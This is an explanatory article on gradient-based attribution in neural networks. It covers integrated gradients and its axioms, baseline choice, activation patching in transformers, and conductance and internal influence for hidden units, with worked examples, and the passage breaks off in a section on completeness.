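# Gradient Attribution Inside Neural Networks: Why There Are So Many Methods and How to Compare Them

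## Integrated gradients and the parts inside a network

Attribution means scoring how much one part of a neural network, or of its input, contributed to a chosen output. A doctor may want to know which pixels of an eye scan led a network to its grade. A researcher may want to know which internal parts of a language model make it write "is" rather than "are". The researcher's question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer the computations inside a trained network. A component is any internal part that can receive a score, and a hidden unit is a single internal value, such as the activation (the output value) of one neuron.

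Many attribution methods start from the gradient. The best known, integrated gradients, dates from 2017 and scores a network's inputs. Later methods score the components inside the network, using many similar formulas that give different results.

### Gradients and saturation

The gradient of an output with respect to some value measures local sensitivity, or how fast the output changes when that value changes slightly and everything else is held fixed. If the gradient is 3, raising the value by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. Software first computes the output in a forward pass through the layers. A single backward pass then computes the gradient of that output with respect to every input and hidden unit, so gradients take very little compute.

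In a linear model, a feature's coefficient times its value is exactly what the feature adds to the output. Multiplying gradient by value applies the same idea to a neural network, but the product is reliable only where the function is roughly linear, and neural networks are nonlinear. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives an example in which a network doubles its input, y = 2x, and then caps the result, z = min(y, 1). (The paper prints "max", but its numbers only fit "min".) The input is x = 1, and the baseline, the reference point for comparison, is x = 0. Between the baseline and the input, y rises from 0 to 2 and z rises from 0 to 1, so the whole increase in z comes through y. But at y = 2 the function is flat. Changing y to 1.99 or 2.01 leaves z at 1, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times value is also 0. This problem is called saturation, where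 the output depends on a unit but the gradient at that point does not reflect it.

The remedy is to average the gradients along the path from the baseline to the input. As x goes from 0 to 1, y goes from 0 to 2. The gradient of z with respect to y is 1 during the first half of the path, where y is below 1, and 0 during the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the total change in y, which is 2, gives 1, exactly how much z rose.

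### The formula

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, built integrated gradients on this averaging and applied it to the features of an input. Write F for the network's output, x for the input, x′ for the baseline, and xᵢ for a single feature, such as one pixel. Draw a straight line from x′ to x, and let α run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attribution to feature i is

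IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In words: the total change in the feature, times the average gradient of the output with respect to that feature along the line.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000 because it was highly nonlinear. For the capped function with five points (x = 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1), the gradient of z with respect to x is 2 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the attribution is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding up the attributions, comparing the total with F(x) − F(x′), and using more points if the two disagree.

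### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their formula from its properties rather than from test scores. Every empirical test they could think of, they wrote, failed to separate a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from artefacts of altering the data. Blacking out the highest-scoring pixels, for instance, may lower the network's score only because the network never met such an image in training. They therefore set out conditions that a good method ought to meet:

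- Completeness: the attributions to all features add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient breaks this rule in the capped example. Completeness implies it.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that return the same output for every possible input receive the same attributions, whatever their internal wiring.
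- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of two other networks, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they receive equal attributions.
- Dummy: a feature on which the output does not depend at all receives zero. (The 2017 paper lists this as a second form of sensitivity.)

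Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, avoid saturation by sending finite differences backward through the network instead of gradients. They fail implementation invariance because the chain rule, which lets gradients be multiplied from layer to layer, does not hold for finite differences in general. Integrated gradients meets all six conditions, and the 2017 paper proves that among methods that follow a single path, only the one that follows a straight line always preserves symmetry.

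### What the baseline decides

The axioms don't determine which baseline to use, and changing the baseline can shift all of the attribution from one feature to another. For example, let F = min(x₁, x₂), with the input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. If the baseline is zero for both features, x₁ is the smaller value along the whole line from baseline to input, so it alone determines the output and receives the full attribution of 1. If the baseline is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, x₁ doesn't change along the line, so it receives 0 and x₂ receives 1. Completeness holds in both cases, because the output rises by 1 and the attributions sum to 1. The attributions differ because they measure each feature's contribution to the change from a different baseline.

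For images, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a black picture as the baseline. They wanted an image that the network scores near zero and that carries no signal of its own. A near-zero score is not enough, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that it scores zero for "elephant", and the attributions would then contain traces of the doctored photograph. Even a black picture is not entirely neutral. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that black pixels are themselves features in an image model, and that an average image, though nearer to realistic data, can still be highly atypical. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the same network and attribution formula throughout. On a quality measure called DiffID, where higher is better, integrated gradients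 scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input.

Choosing a baseline is harder for text. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) used an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. No word has that embedding, so the baseline is not a valid input. The paper's justification is that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural way to represent a word with no importance. Research on the internal parts of language models often uses a second real sentence as the baseline instead.

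### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind modern language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token's position a vector, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer reads from these vectors and adds its result back to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token that might come next, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

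Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers both write to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions, for example from a noun to the place where its verb will appear. MLP layers process each position separately, and each typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Researchers also score units that are not part of the model's architecture. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) train an auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features, which people find easier to interpret than neurons.

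*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole model as a graph. Its nodes are components, and an edge runs from one node to another when the output of the first is a direct input to the second. Because the residual stream is a sum, an early head's output is part of the input to every later layer, so edges greatly outnumber nodes. Researchers choose the size of a node, which may be a whole layer or a single neuron at a single token position. A circuit is a subset of nodes and edges that someone claims is responsible for a particular task, and most methods for scoring components are used to find circuits.

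### Counterfactual inputs and activation patching

Suppose the task is subject–verb agreement. A model should favour "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers". The second prompt is a counterfactual input for the first, meaning a minimal change that reverses the correct answer. Marks and colleagues measure the model's preference as m = log P("are") − log P("is"), which is negative when the model favours the singular verb. Much of their data comes from *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), in which Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues switched the subject between singular and plural in six kinds of sentence structure and measured how single neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, affected the choice of verb.

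Activation patching uses such a pair to measure what one component does:

1. Run the model on "The teachers" and save the component's activation.
2. Run the model on "The teacher" and record m.
3. Run it on "The teacher" again, but overwrite that one component with the saved value and let everything downstream recompute.
4. Subtract the m of step 2 from the m of step 3.

The result is the component's indirect effect. With a for the component's activation and a′ for its value on the counterfactual input,

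IE = m(x, with a set to a′) − m(x)

Suppose m is −3 on "The teacher" and +3 on "The teachers", and overwriting one neuron moves m from −3 to −1. The neuron's indirect effect is 2, against a total effect of 6 for changing the whole prompt. When the counterfactual is the baseline, integrated gradients gives the opposite signs, because it measures the change from baseline to input. The term "indirect effect" comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics for estimating how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this analysis to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, with heads and neurons as the intermediate variables.

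A simpler experiment, ablation with a constant, overwrites the component with zero or its average activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer counterfactual values because zero has no special meaning inside a network and because constants tend to push the model further from its normal states. A counterfactual also isolates one property. If the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching with activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark, while patching with activations from an Italian version of the prompt finds those that store the language. However, each patch misses components that don't respond to the change. A different counterfactual therefore amounts to a different task, so *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixes the counterfactual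 for every example in advance.

The result also depends on the direction of the patch. The steps above put a counterfactual value into a run on the original prompt, which practitioners call noising. Denoising does the reverse and puts the original value into a run on the counterfactual prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda show the difference with two components that both feed a third. If the third needs only one of them, noising just one changes nothing, but denoising just one restores the behaviour. If the third needs both, noising just one breaks the behaviour, but denoising just one doesn't restore it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) ranks attention heads both ways. On subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by one word, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On a task where GPT-2 medium must work out which of two people receives an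 object, with counterfactuals further from the original prompt, the correlation fell to 0.15. A component can therefore have more than one "indirect effect", even when each is computed exactly.

Patching takes one forward pass per component for every pair of prompts, so it has to be approximated when there are too many components. A full sweep over the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small is easy. But Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching them all would take that many forward passes, and patching every edge would take even more.

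### What the 2017 paper left open

A backward pass computes the gradient at all of those nodes at once, and integrated gradients can keep saturation from hiding the important ones. Sundararajan and colleagues did not combine the two. They defined attribution only for input features and acknowledged in their conclusion that they had not addressed "the logic employed by the network". A year later, Dhamdhere and colleagues observed that papers on hidden units tended to use activation, or activation times gradient, as a proxy for importance. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so its activation is never negative and cannot show whether the neuron raises or lowers the network's output. Activation times gradient gives 0 for y in the capped example.

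Applying the input formula to a hidden unit requires a further choice, because a user can set a pixel freely but the input determines a hidden unit's value. One option is to move the input from the baseline and let all the units in the layer change with it. Another is to set the unit directly and keep the input fixed. Both give 1 in the capped example, since y is the only unit there. In a layer with thousands of units that feed the same nonlinear functions, the results can differ. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the guide to an open-source library of attribution methods, lists ten ways to score the units of a hidden layer.

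## Why the axioms did not settle on one method for hidden units

The 2017 axioms were claimed to single out integrated gradients as the right method for inputs. Later papers found gaps in this claim and closed them by adding conditions. Even the corrected theorems do not settle how to score hidden units, because some axioms lose their meaning inside a network and researchers wanted the scores for different purposes.

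### A theorem from cost sharing

The claim rests on a theorem from economics. Suppose several towns share a reservoir. A function F gives the total cost of meeting their demands for water, and a cost-sharing rule splits that cost among them. If input features replace the demands and the network's output replaces the cost, a cost-sharing rule becomes an attribution method with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients corresponds to a rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974.

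Their rule is a path method. A path method moves the features from the baseline to the input along some curve γ(t) and credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes:

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt

Here γᵢ′(t) is the rate at which feature i changes at t. Integrated gradients uses a straight line for γ. A path is monotone if no feature reverses direction along it. In 2004 Eric Friedman proved that a cost-sharing rule satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods.

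Sundararajan and colleagues argued for uniqueness in two steps. They first claimed, citing Friedman, that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They then argued that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry.

Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that an average over several paths can also satisfy every axiom. The Shapley value, another rule from cost sharing, switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages the results over all possible orders. Take F = min(x₁, x₂) again, with a baseline of zero and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Whichever feature switches second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each receives 1/2, whereas integrated gradients gives everything to x₁. They called a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". Their objections to the Shapley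 value were mostly practical. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which gives far too many orders to evaluate them all, and partly switched images may be unlike anything in the training data.

### The gaps and their repair

Friedman's theorem assumes that zero demand costs nothing, that extra demand never lowers the cost, and that nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks do not satisfy any of these assumptions in general, since their outputs can fall as well as rise when an input increases. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the 2017 claim is false without those assumptions.

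Their counterexample is F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0):

1. On the first leg x₂ rises while x₁ is 0, so the output stays at 0 and nobody earns anything.
2. On the second leg x₁ rises while x₂ is 1. The output climbs to 1, and x₁ earns 1.
3. On the last leg x₂ falls back to 0. The output drops to 0, and x₂ earns −1.

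The attributions are (1, −1). They add up to the change in output, which is 0, and the method satisfies the other three axioms as well. But F never decreases when either feature rises, and on such a function a monotone path can only produce attributions of zero or more. So the method is not an average of monotone path methods, which contradicts the 2017 claim that it must be. It also gives x₂ an attribution of −1, even though x₂ has the same value in the input as in the baseline. Because some methods can do this, completeness does not imply the sensitivity axiom for attribution methods in general, though it does for integrated gradients and other monotone path methods.

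Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may receive a negative attribution if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. The only methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are weighted averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds to F a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then uses linearity to remove the added part. Another theorem covers networks with ReLU and max functions, provided the paths do not run along the kinks where the gradient is undefined. It remained an open question whether some method outside the path family could satisfy the original four axioms.

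The symmetry step also had a gap. Symmetry constrains a method only when two features have the same baseline value and the same input value. In 2021, Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas pointed out that a path could be straight in those cases, bend in all others, and still preserve symmetry.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closed this gap and gave three more derivations of the same formula. Two of the derivations use affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

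| Route | Conditions that together leave only integrated gradients | The distinctive condition in words |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, a single path, symmetry, affine scale invariance | Interchangeable features with equal values receive equal attributions, and the path keeps its shape when units change |
| Proportionality | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features, each share is proportional to the feature's value |
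| Monotonicity | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | A feature to which the output is everywhere at least as sensitive receives at least as much per unit of change |
| Products of powers | A fixed split for products of powers, continuity | The product x₁³x₂ splits 3 to 1, and attributions to ever closer polynomial approximations converge on those of the function |

Each axiomatic argument relies on a condition that someone could reasonably reject. For example, the Shapley value splits x₁³x₂ equally between x₁ and x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more natural for investors sharing a return than for the inputs of a network. They think there is probably no single best attribution method, and suggest using the distinctive conditions to decide when integrated gradients is preferable.

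### What changes inside the network

Implementation invariance is the first axiom to fail for hidden units. The capped network has a single hidden unit y = 2x and the output min(y, 1). A network with two hidden units, each equal to x, and the output min(y₁ + y₂, 1) returns the same output for every x. For the change from x = 0 to x = 1, a complete and symmetric method attributes 1 to the single unit in the first network and 1/2 to each unit in the second. The axiom requires identical attributions, but the two networks don't share a list of hidden units on which to compare them. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained the axiom, they called an intermediate function between input and output an "implementation detail", and a hidden unit is such a function.

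A weaker version of the axiom is still possible. Splitting the network at one layer gives F(x) = G(H(x)), where H maps the input to the layer's activations and G maps those activations to the output. We can then require the scores to depend only on the functions H and G, not on how they are programmed. The scores still depend on where we split the network.

Completeness also depends on the split, since it only holds for a set of units that all the information passes through. The attention heads in one transformer layer are not such a set, because the residual stream carries information around them. Suppose a head computes 2x and adds it to a stream that already holds x. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output goes from 0 to 3, with the head contributing 2 and the stream 1. Circuits raise another problem because they span many layers. If the attributions in each full layer add up to 3, those in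 ten such layers add up to 30, so together they no longer divide up the change in output.

The path causes the most serious difficulty. Moving the input along a straight line generally moves the hidden units along a curve, because the layers in between are nonlinear. Suppose the output is G = h₁h₂, where h₁ equals the input x, and h₂ rises from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 by x = 1. Products like this are common because the MLP layers in most modern language models multiply pairs of internal values.

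Conductance (Dhamdhere et al., 2018) follows the curve. Along it, h₁ increases by 1 while h₂ averages 1/2, so h₁ receives 1/2. The unit h₂ contributes 1/4 as it rises and −3/4 as it falls, because h₁ is larger by then, so h₂ receives −1/2. A straight line in activation space from (0, 0) to (1, 0) keeps h₂ at 0, so the output never changes and both units receive 0. Both pairs of scores satisfy completeness, because each sums to 0 and the output is 0 at both ends.

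Applied to this layer, non-decreasing positivity would rule out conductance, because h₂ receives a negative score even though G never falls when either unit rises. The axiom that repaired the theorem for inputs therefore excludes one of the most direct extensions of integrated gradients to hidden units. Lundstrom and colleagues noticed that conductance may follow a path that doubles back, and they took this as a sign that such paths are useful. The straight line has a different weakness, which is that its midpoint is (0.5, 0), a state this network never reaches because x = 0.5 produces (0.5, 1). None of the four lists of axioms from 2023 includes a preference for states that the network can produce.

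### Sharing out a difference or predicting an intervention

Some researchers wanted scores that divide up a change in output, while others wanted scores that predict the effect of overwriting a single component. Two small examples show that one set of scores cannot do both. In each example, the units h₁ and h₂ go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the output also goes from 0 to 1.

| Output function | Attribution to each unit under completeness and symmetry | Drop in output when one unit returns to 0 |
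|---|---|---|
| min(h₁ + h₂, 1), where either unit is enough | 1/2 | 0 |
| h₁h₂, where both units are necessary | 1/2 | 1 |

A complete and symmetric method gives 1/2 in both rows. Each intervention effect is 0 in one row and 1 in the other, so the effects add up to 0 and 2 respectively. Completeness is the right requirement for dividing up credit, but there is no reason to insist on it when the goal is to find out which heads can safely be overwritten.

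The experiments in the conductance paper show the same split. Dhamdhere and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs and, for each method, removed the ten highest-scoring filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern) one at a time. They then correlated the scores with the drops in the network's output. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.79 for conductance. In a second test, they used the top-scoring filters to train small classifiers to distinguish five kinds of image. With five filters, the average accuracy over four such tasks was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation. They argued that the first test favors gradient times activation because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. But that similarity is an advantage for a researcher who wants to predict the effect of removing one component.

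### Leino's axioms for internal influence

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, wrote axioms for hidden units directly. They ask the user to specify three things: a slice, meaning a split of the network into H and G; a quantity of interest, such as the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible"; and a distribution of interest P, meaning the set of inputs under study and how much weight each one has. The influence of unit j is then the average gradient over those inputs:

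χⱼ = ∫ ∂G/∂hⱼ (H(x)) × P(x) dx

Leino and colleagues begin with axioms for inputs, extend them to internal layers, and prove that only measures of this form satisfy them. The formula makes several properties easy to check:

- If the network is linear from the slice onwards, each unit's influence equals its coefficient.
- Only gradients at inputs that P covers affect the score, so two networks with the same gradients there give their units the same influence.
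- If P is a mixture of two distributions, the influence is the same mixture of the two separate influences.

Leino and colleagues say their attention to "distributional faithfulness" is an important difference from earlier axiomatic work. If P spreads evenly over the line between a baseline and an input, their measure comes close to integrated gradients, but it leaves out how much the unit changed. In the capped network, where y = 2x and the output is min(y, 1), the influence of y between x = 0 and x = 1 is 0.5 and its conductance is 1.

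Leaving out that factor can change the sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a unit y = −x that passes straight to the output. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. Conductance gives the unit −1, but its internal influence is +1, which they consider clearly wrong. The +1 is wrong as a share of the change, but it correctly describes how the output would respond if the unit's value rose.

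Leino and colleagues used such answers to look for small groups of units that capture what a network has learned about a class. For each class, they kept some of the 4,096 units in one layer of an image classifier, set the rest to zero, and used what remained to detect that class. They tried different numbers of units and reported the best result. For chainsaws, the full network detected 14% of the relevant images. The best version with units chosen by influence detected 71%, compared with 21% for the best version with units chosen by activation, and none of the three produced a false positive. The best influence-based versions kept less than a quarter of the units, while activation-based versions needed at least half to match the full network. Averaging over a class makes sense for this task, which does not require scores that add up.

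### The case for a straight line between layers

There is another argument for using integrated gradients to score the connections between two layers. Here the input is the first layer's activations, and the output is one feature in the next layer. The activations form a vector, which we can describe in any coordinates, including ones where one axis points from the baseline to the actual activations. The activations differ from the baseline only along that axis, so it should receive all of the attribution. Among monotone paths, only the straight line, which integrated gradients uses, guarantees this for every function.

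A small example shows how a bent path fails. Two units go from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with the first moving before the second. The layer can also be described by the units' sum, s, and their difference, d (the first minus the second). If the output is s × d, the bent path attributes −1 to d and +1 to s, even though d is 0 at both ends. On the straight line, d stays at 0 throughout, and both attributions are 0.

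The argument assumes monotone paths, so it needs non-decreasing positivity as well. It also assumes that a layer has no preferred coordinates. That is plausible for the residual stream but doubtful for neurons, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this property as the likely reason the neurons inside an MLP make better units of analysis than the MLP's output.

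The axioms also leave the choice of baseline open. Suppose a ReLU unit receives −1 on half the data and 1 on the other half. Its average input is 0, which gives an output of 0, but its average output is 0.5. So if every layer uses its own average as the baseline, the attributions in one layer no longer add up to those in the next.

Shared axioms could still have produced a single formula for one layer if everyone had agreed to treat the layer as the input and had accepted any of the four lists of axioms from 2023. That formula would have been integrated gradients along a straight line in activation space, with all the units moving together. But everyone would have had to want completeness, and the agreement would not have settled how to compare units in different layers.

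### How the formulas multiplied

Dhamdhere and colleagues showed that conductance satisfies completeness within a layer, linearity and a version of the dummy axiom. They had no uniqueness theorem, and they acknowledged that they had no result showing conductance was the best possible definition. They called it "mathematically natural" because it comes from splitting integrated gradients with the chain rule. By the end of 2018 there were two principled ways to score a hidden unit: a method with its own axioms, and conductance, which inherited most of its properties from integrated gradients. The two could disagree even on the sign of a unit's score.

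Arora and colleagues attribute the "profusion of differing techniques" to the fact that the 2017 paper did not cover hidden units. They consider conductance arguably the most principled extension, and regret that recent benchmarks leave it out. The benchmarks instead include IG-inputs, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov published in 2024, apparently without knowing of conductance, and IG-activations, from Marks and colleagues' work on sparse feature circuits. IG-inputs averages the gradient and then multiplies it by the unit's total change. Arora and colleagues regard this as a misspecified version of conductance that works well when the unit changes at a steady rate.

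The 2017 axioms did not address hidden units, which left researchers room to invent methods. That only partly explains why there are so many, since conductance filled the gap within a year. The later formulas came from circuit research, where researchers compared methods against activation patching. Arora and colleagues describe attribution patching as a linear approximation to the indirect effect, and IG-inputs as a way to improve that approximation by taking more steps. By that standard, a formula that breaks completeness but predicts the effect of a patch more accurately is an improvement.

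### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that when an attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity, somebody who uses its scores to infer how a model behaves may do no better than random guessing. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular adaptation of the Shapley value, both satisfy these axioms. The result requires the class of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet. It covers several common tasks: describing the model's behaviour near an input, finding features on which the model relies by mistake, and advising a person which features to change to get a different decision.

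A single feature is enough to see how this can happen. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

- F(x) = x
- F(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases. At the input, the first model has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of −1. A small increase in the feature therefore raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, even though the attributions are the same. If the two models are equally likely, someone predicting the direction from the attribution alone will be right half the time.

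The ambiguity remains when a model has more features. But if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then linearity and dummy together make each feature's attribution equal to the change in its own function. The ambiguity also remains when a complete and linear method is applied to a hidden layer, because the function G from that layer to the output is itself a neural network with the hidden units as its inputs.

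The theorem describes what can go wrong across a class of models, so it does not imply that integrated gradients performs at chance on a given trained network. Only a test on that network can show how well the scores work. The theorem is also not a problem for a user who wants to divide up the difference between two outputs, since a complete method does that by construction.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely, then evaluating the model repeatedly to find the answer. They report that this simple approach can outperform many complex attribution methods. For the two models above, one extra evaluation at x = 1.01 is enough to find the direction. Activation patching applies the same approach inside a network. When patching every component would take too much compute, a researcher can use attribution to estimate the patching results and check a sample of the estimates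 against real patches. Another option is to train the scores directly on the task.

The 2026 survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* instead treats the choice of axioms as a "modeling decision" that every study should report. It cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. According to the survey, asking which explanation is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. It credits Bilodeau and colleagues with showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions, but their stated result is that integrated gradients can fail to reveal how the model behaves even though it satisfies completeness and linearity. Reporting the axioms therefore makes a score easier to interpret, but researchers still need to test the score against the task it is meant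 to serve.

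## Integrating along a path: four versions for hidden units

Four main methods extend integrated gradients to hidden units: internal influence, conductance, IG-inputs and IG-activations. Each averages a gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input. They differ in whether the input or the hidden units move along the path, and in how the unit's own change enters the score. These choices can reverse the ranking of hidden units, even in a network with only two.

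### An example with two hidden units

The example network takes a single number x. One hidden unit copies it (h₁ = x), the other squares it (h₂ = x²), and the output is their product (F = h₁h₂). The baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 2. From baseline to input, h₁ rises from 0 to 2, h₂ from 0 to 4, and F from 0 to 8.

If h₂ stays fixed, F changes h₂ times as fast as h₁, so the gradient of F with respect to h₁ is h₂. Likewise, the gradient with respect to h₂ is h₁. At a point x between the baseline and the input, these gradients are x² and x, respectively. Every score below measures the change from baseline to input, so a positive score means the unit helped raise the output.

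### Internal influence

Internal influence is the average gradient at a unit over a chosen set of inputs. When that set is the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, the formula becomes

Infⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The notation means the gradient of the output with respect to unit j when the network's input is x′ + α(x − x′). In the example, the average of x² between 0 and 2 is 4/3 and the average of x is 1, so internal influence ranks h₁ above h₂.

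Leino and colleagues derive the average from the properties listed in the previous section. At a single input, the network must have the same influence as a linear function with the same slope, so the influence must be the gradient. The rule for mixtures of inputs then makes the influence over many inputs the average of their gradients. To extend this to hidden units, they add two requirements: a unit's score may not depend on how one divides up the rest of the network, and a hidden unit that always equals some input must have that input's influence.

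The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass for each point on the line. A backward pass returns the gradient at every hidden unit, so the same passes can be used for all layers. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) applies the measure in this form to BERT, an early Google language model, and estimates the average from separate points on the line.

Internal influence depends on the scale of the hidden units. If we rewrite the example with h₂ = x²/10 and F = 10h₁h₂, the network still computes x³, but the gradient with respect to h₂ is now 10x, which averages 10. The influence of h₁ is still 4/3, so the ranking has reversed even though h₂ carries the same information as before. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, attribute the measure's poor results in practice to this neglect of scale.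 The other three methods multiply the gradient by the unit's change, which shrinks by the same factor as the gradient grows, so rescaling a unit does not affect their scores.

Leino and colleagues do not regard the missing factor as a mistake. They distinguish influence, which measures how sensitive the output is to a unit, from attribution, which measures how much of the output belongs to it, and they see no reason why an influence measure should satisfy completeness. They also cite an analysis of two indices of voting power, only one of which satisfies completeness. The appropriate index depends on how statistically independent the voters are.

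### Conductance

Conductance starts from the integrated gradients of the inputs and asks how much of each input's attribution passes through a given hidden unit. The chain rule supplies the answer. An input xᵢ affects the output through the units of a layer, so the gradient of F with respect to xᵢ is a sum over those units, and each term of the sum belongs to one unit:

Condᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ × ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ dα

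The second example is a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both go from 0 to 1. Its hidden units are a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁, and its output is their product, which rises from 0 to 2.

| | Through a | Through b | Integrated gradients of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Conductance of the unit | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each row adds up to the ordinary integrated gradient of one input, and each column adds up to the total conductance of one hidden unit, which is what people usually mean by conductance. The cells show which pixels or words a unit responds to when it affects the output.

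Conductance takes a lot of computation in this form because it needs the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues reported that their TensorFlow implementation required several extra gradient operators and "didn't scale very well", so they limited one of their experiments to 100 images.

Shrikumar and colleagues found a much cheaper way to get the column totals. As α goes from 0 to 1, each input moves at the constant rate xᵢ − xᵢ′. Adding (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ over all inputs therefore gives the rate at which the hidden unit itself moves, dhⱼ/dα. The sum over inputs disappears:

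Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ × dhⱼ/dα dα

This is the path method from cost sharing, applied to a layer, with the path that the layer's activations follow as the input moves. To approximate it, divide the line into n steps with endpoints x⁽⁰⁾ = x′, x⁽¹⁾ and so on up to x⁽ⁿ⁾ = x. At each endpoint after the baseline, multiply the gradient at the unit by the change in the unit since the previous point, and add up the products:

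Condⱼ ≈ Σₖ ∂F/∂hⱼ (x⁽ᵏ⁾) × (hⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − hⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾))

Ordinary software already computes both factors during a forward and a backward pass. Attribution for all the hidden units in the model takes n such pairs of passes, plus one forward pass at the baseline.

In the two-unit example, h₁ changes at the same rate as x, so its conductance is the integral of x² from 0 to 2, which is 8/3. h₂ changes 2x times as fast as x, so its conductance is the integral of x × 2x over the same range, which is 16/3. The scores add up to 8, and h₂ now ranks above h₁. Most of the growth in h₂ happens late on the path, when h₁ is large, so a given increase in h₂ adds more to the output.

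### Why conductance adds up, and when it does not

To prove completeness, suppose the output depends on the input only through a set of hidden units, so that F(x) = G(h₁(x), h₂(x), …).

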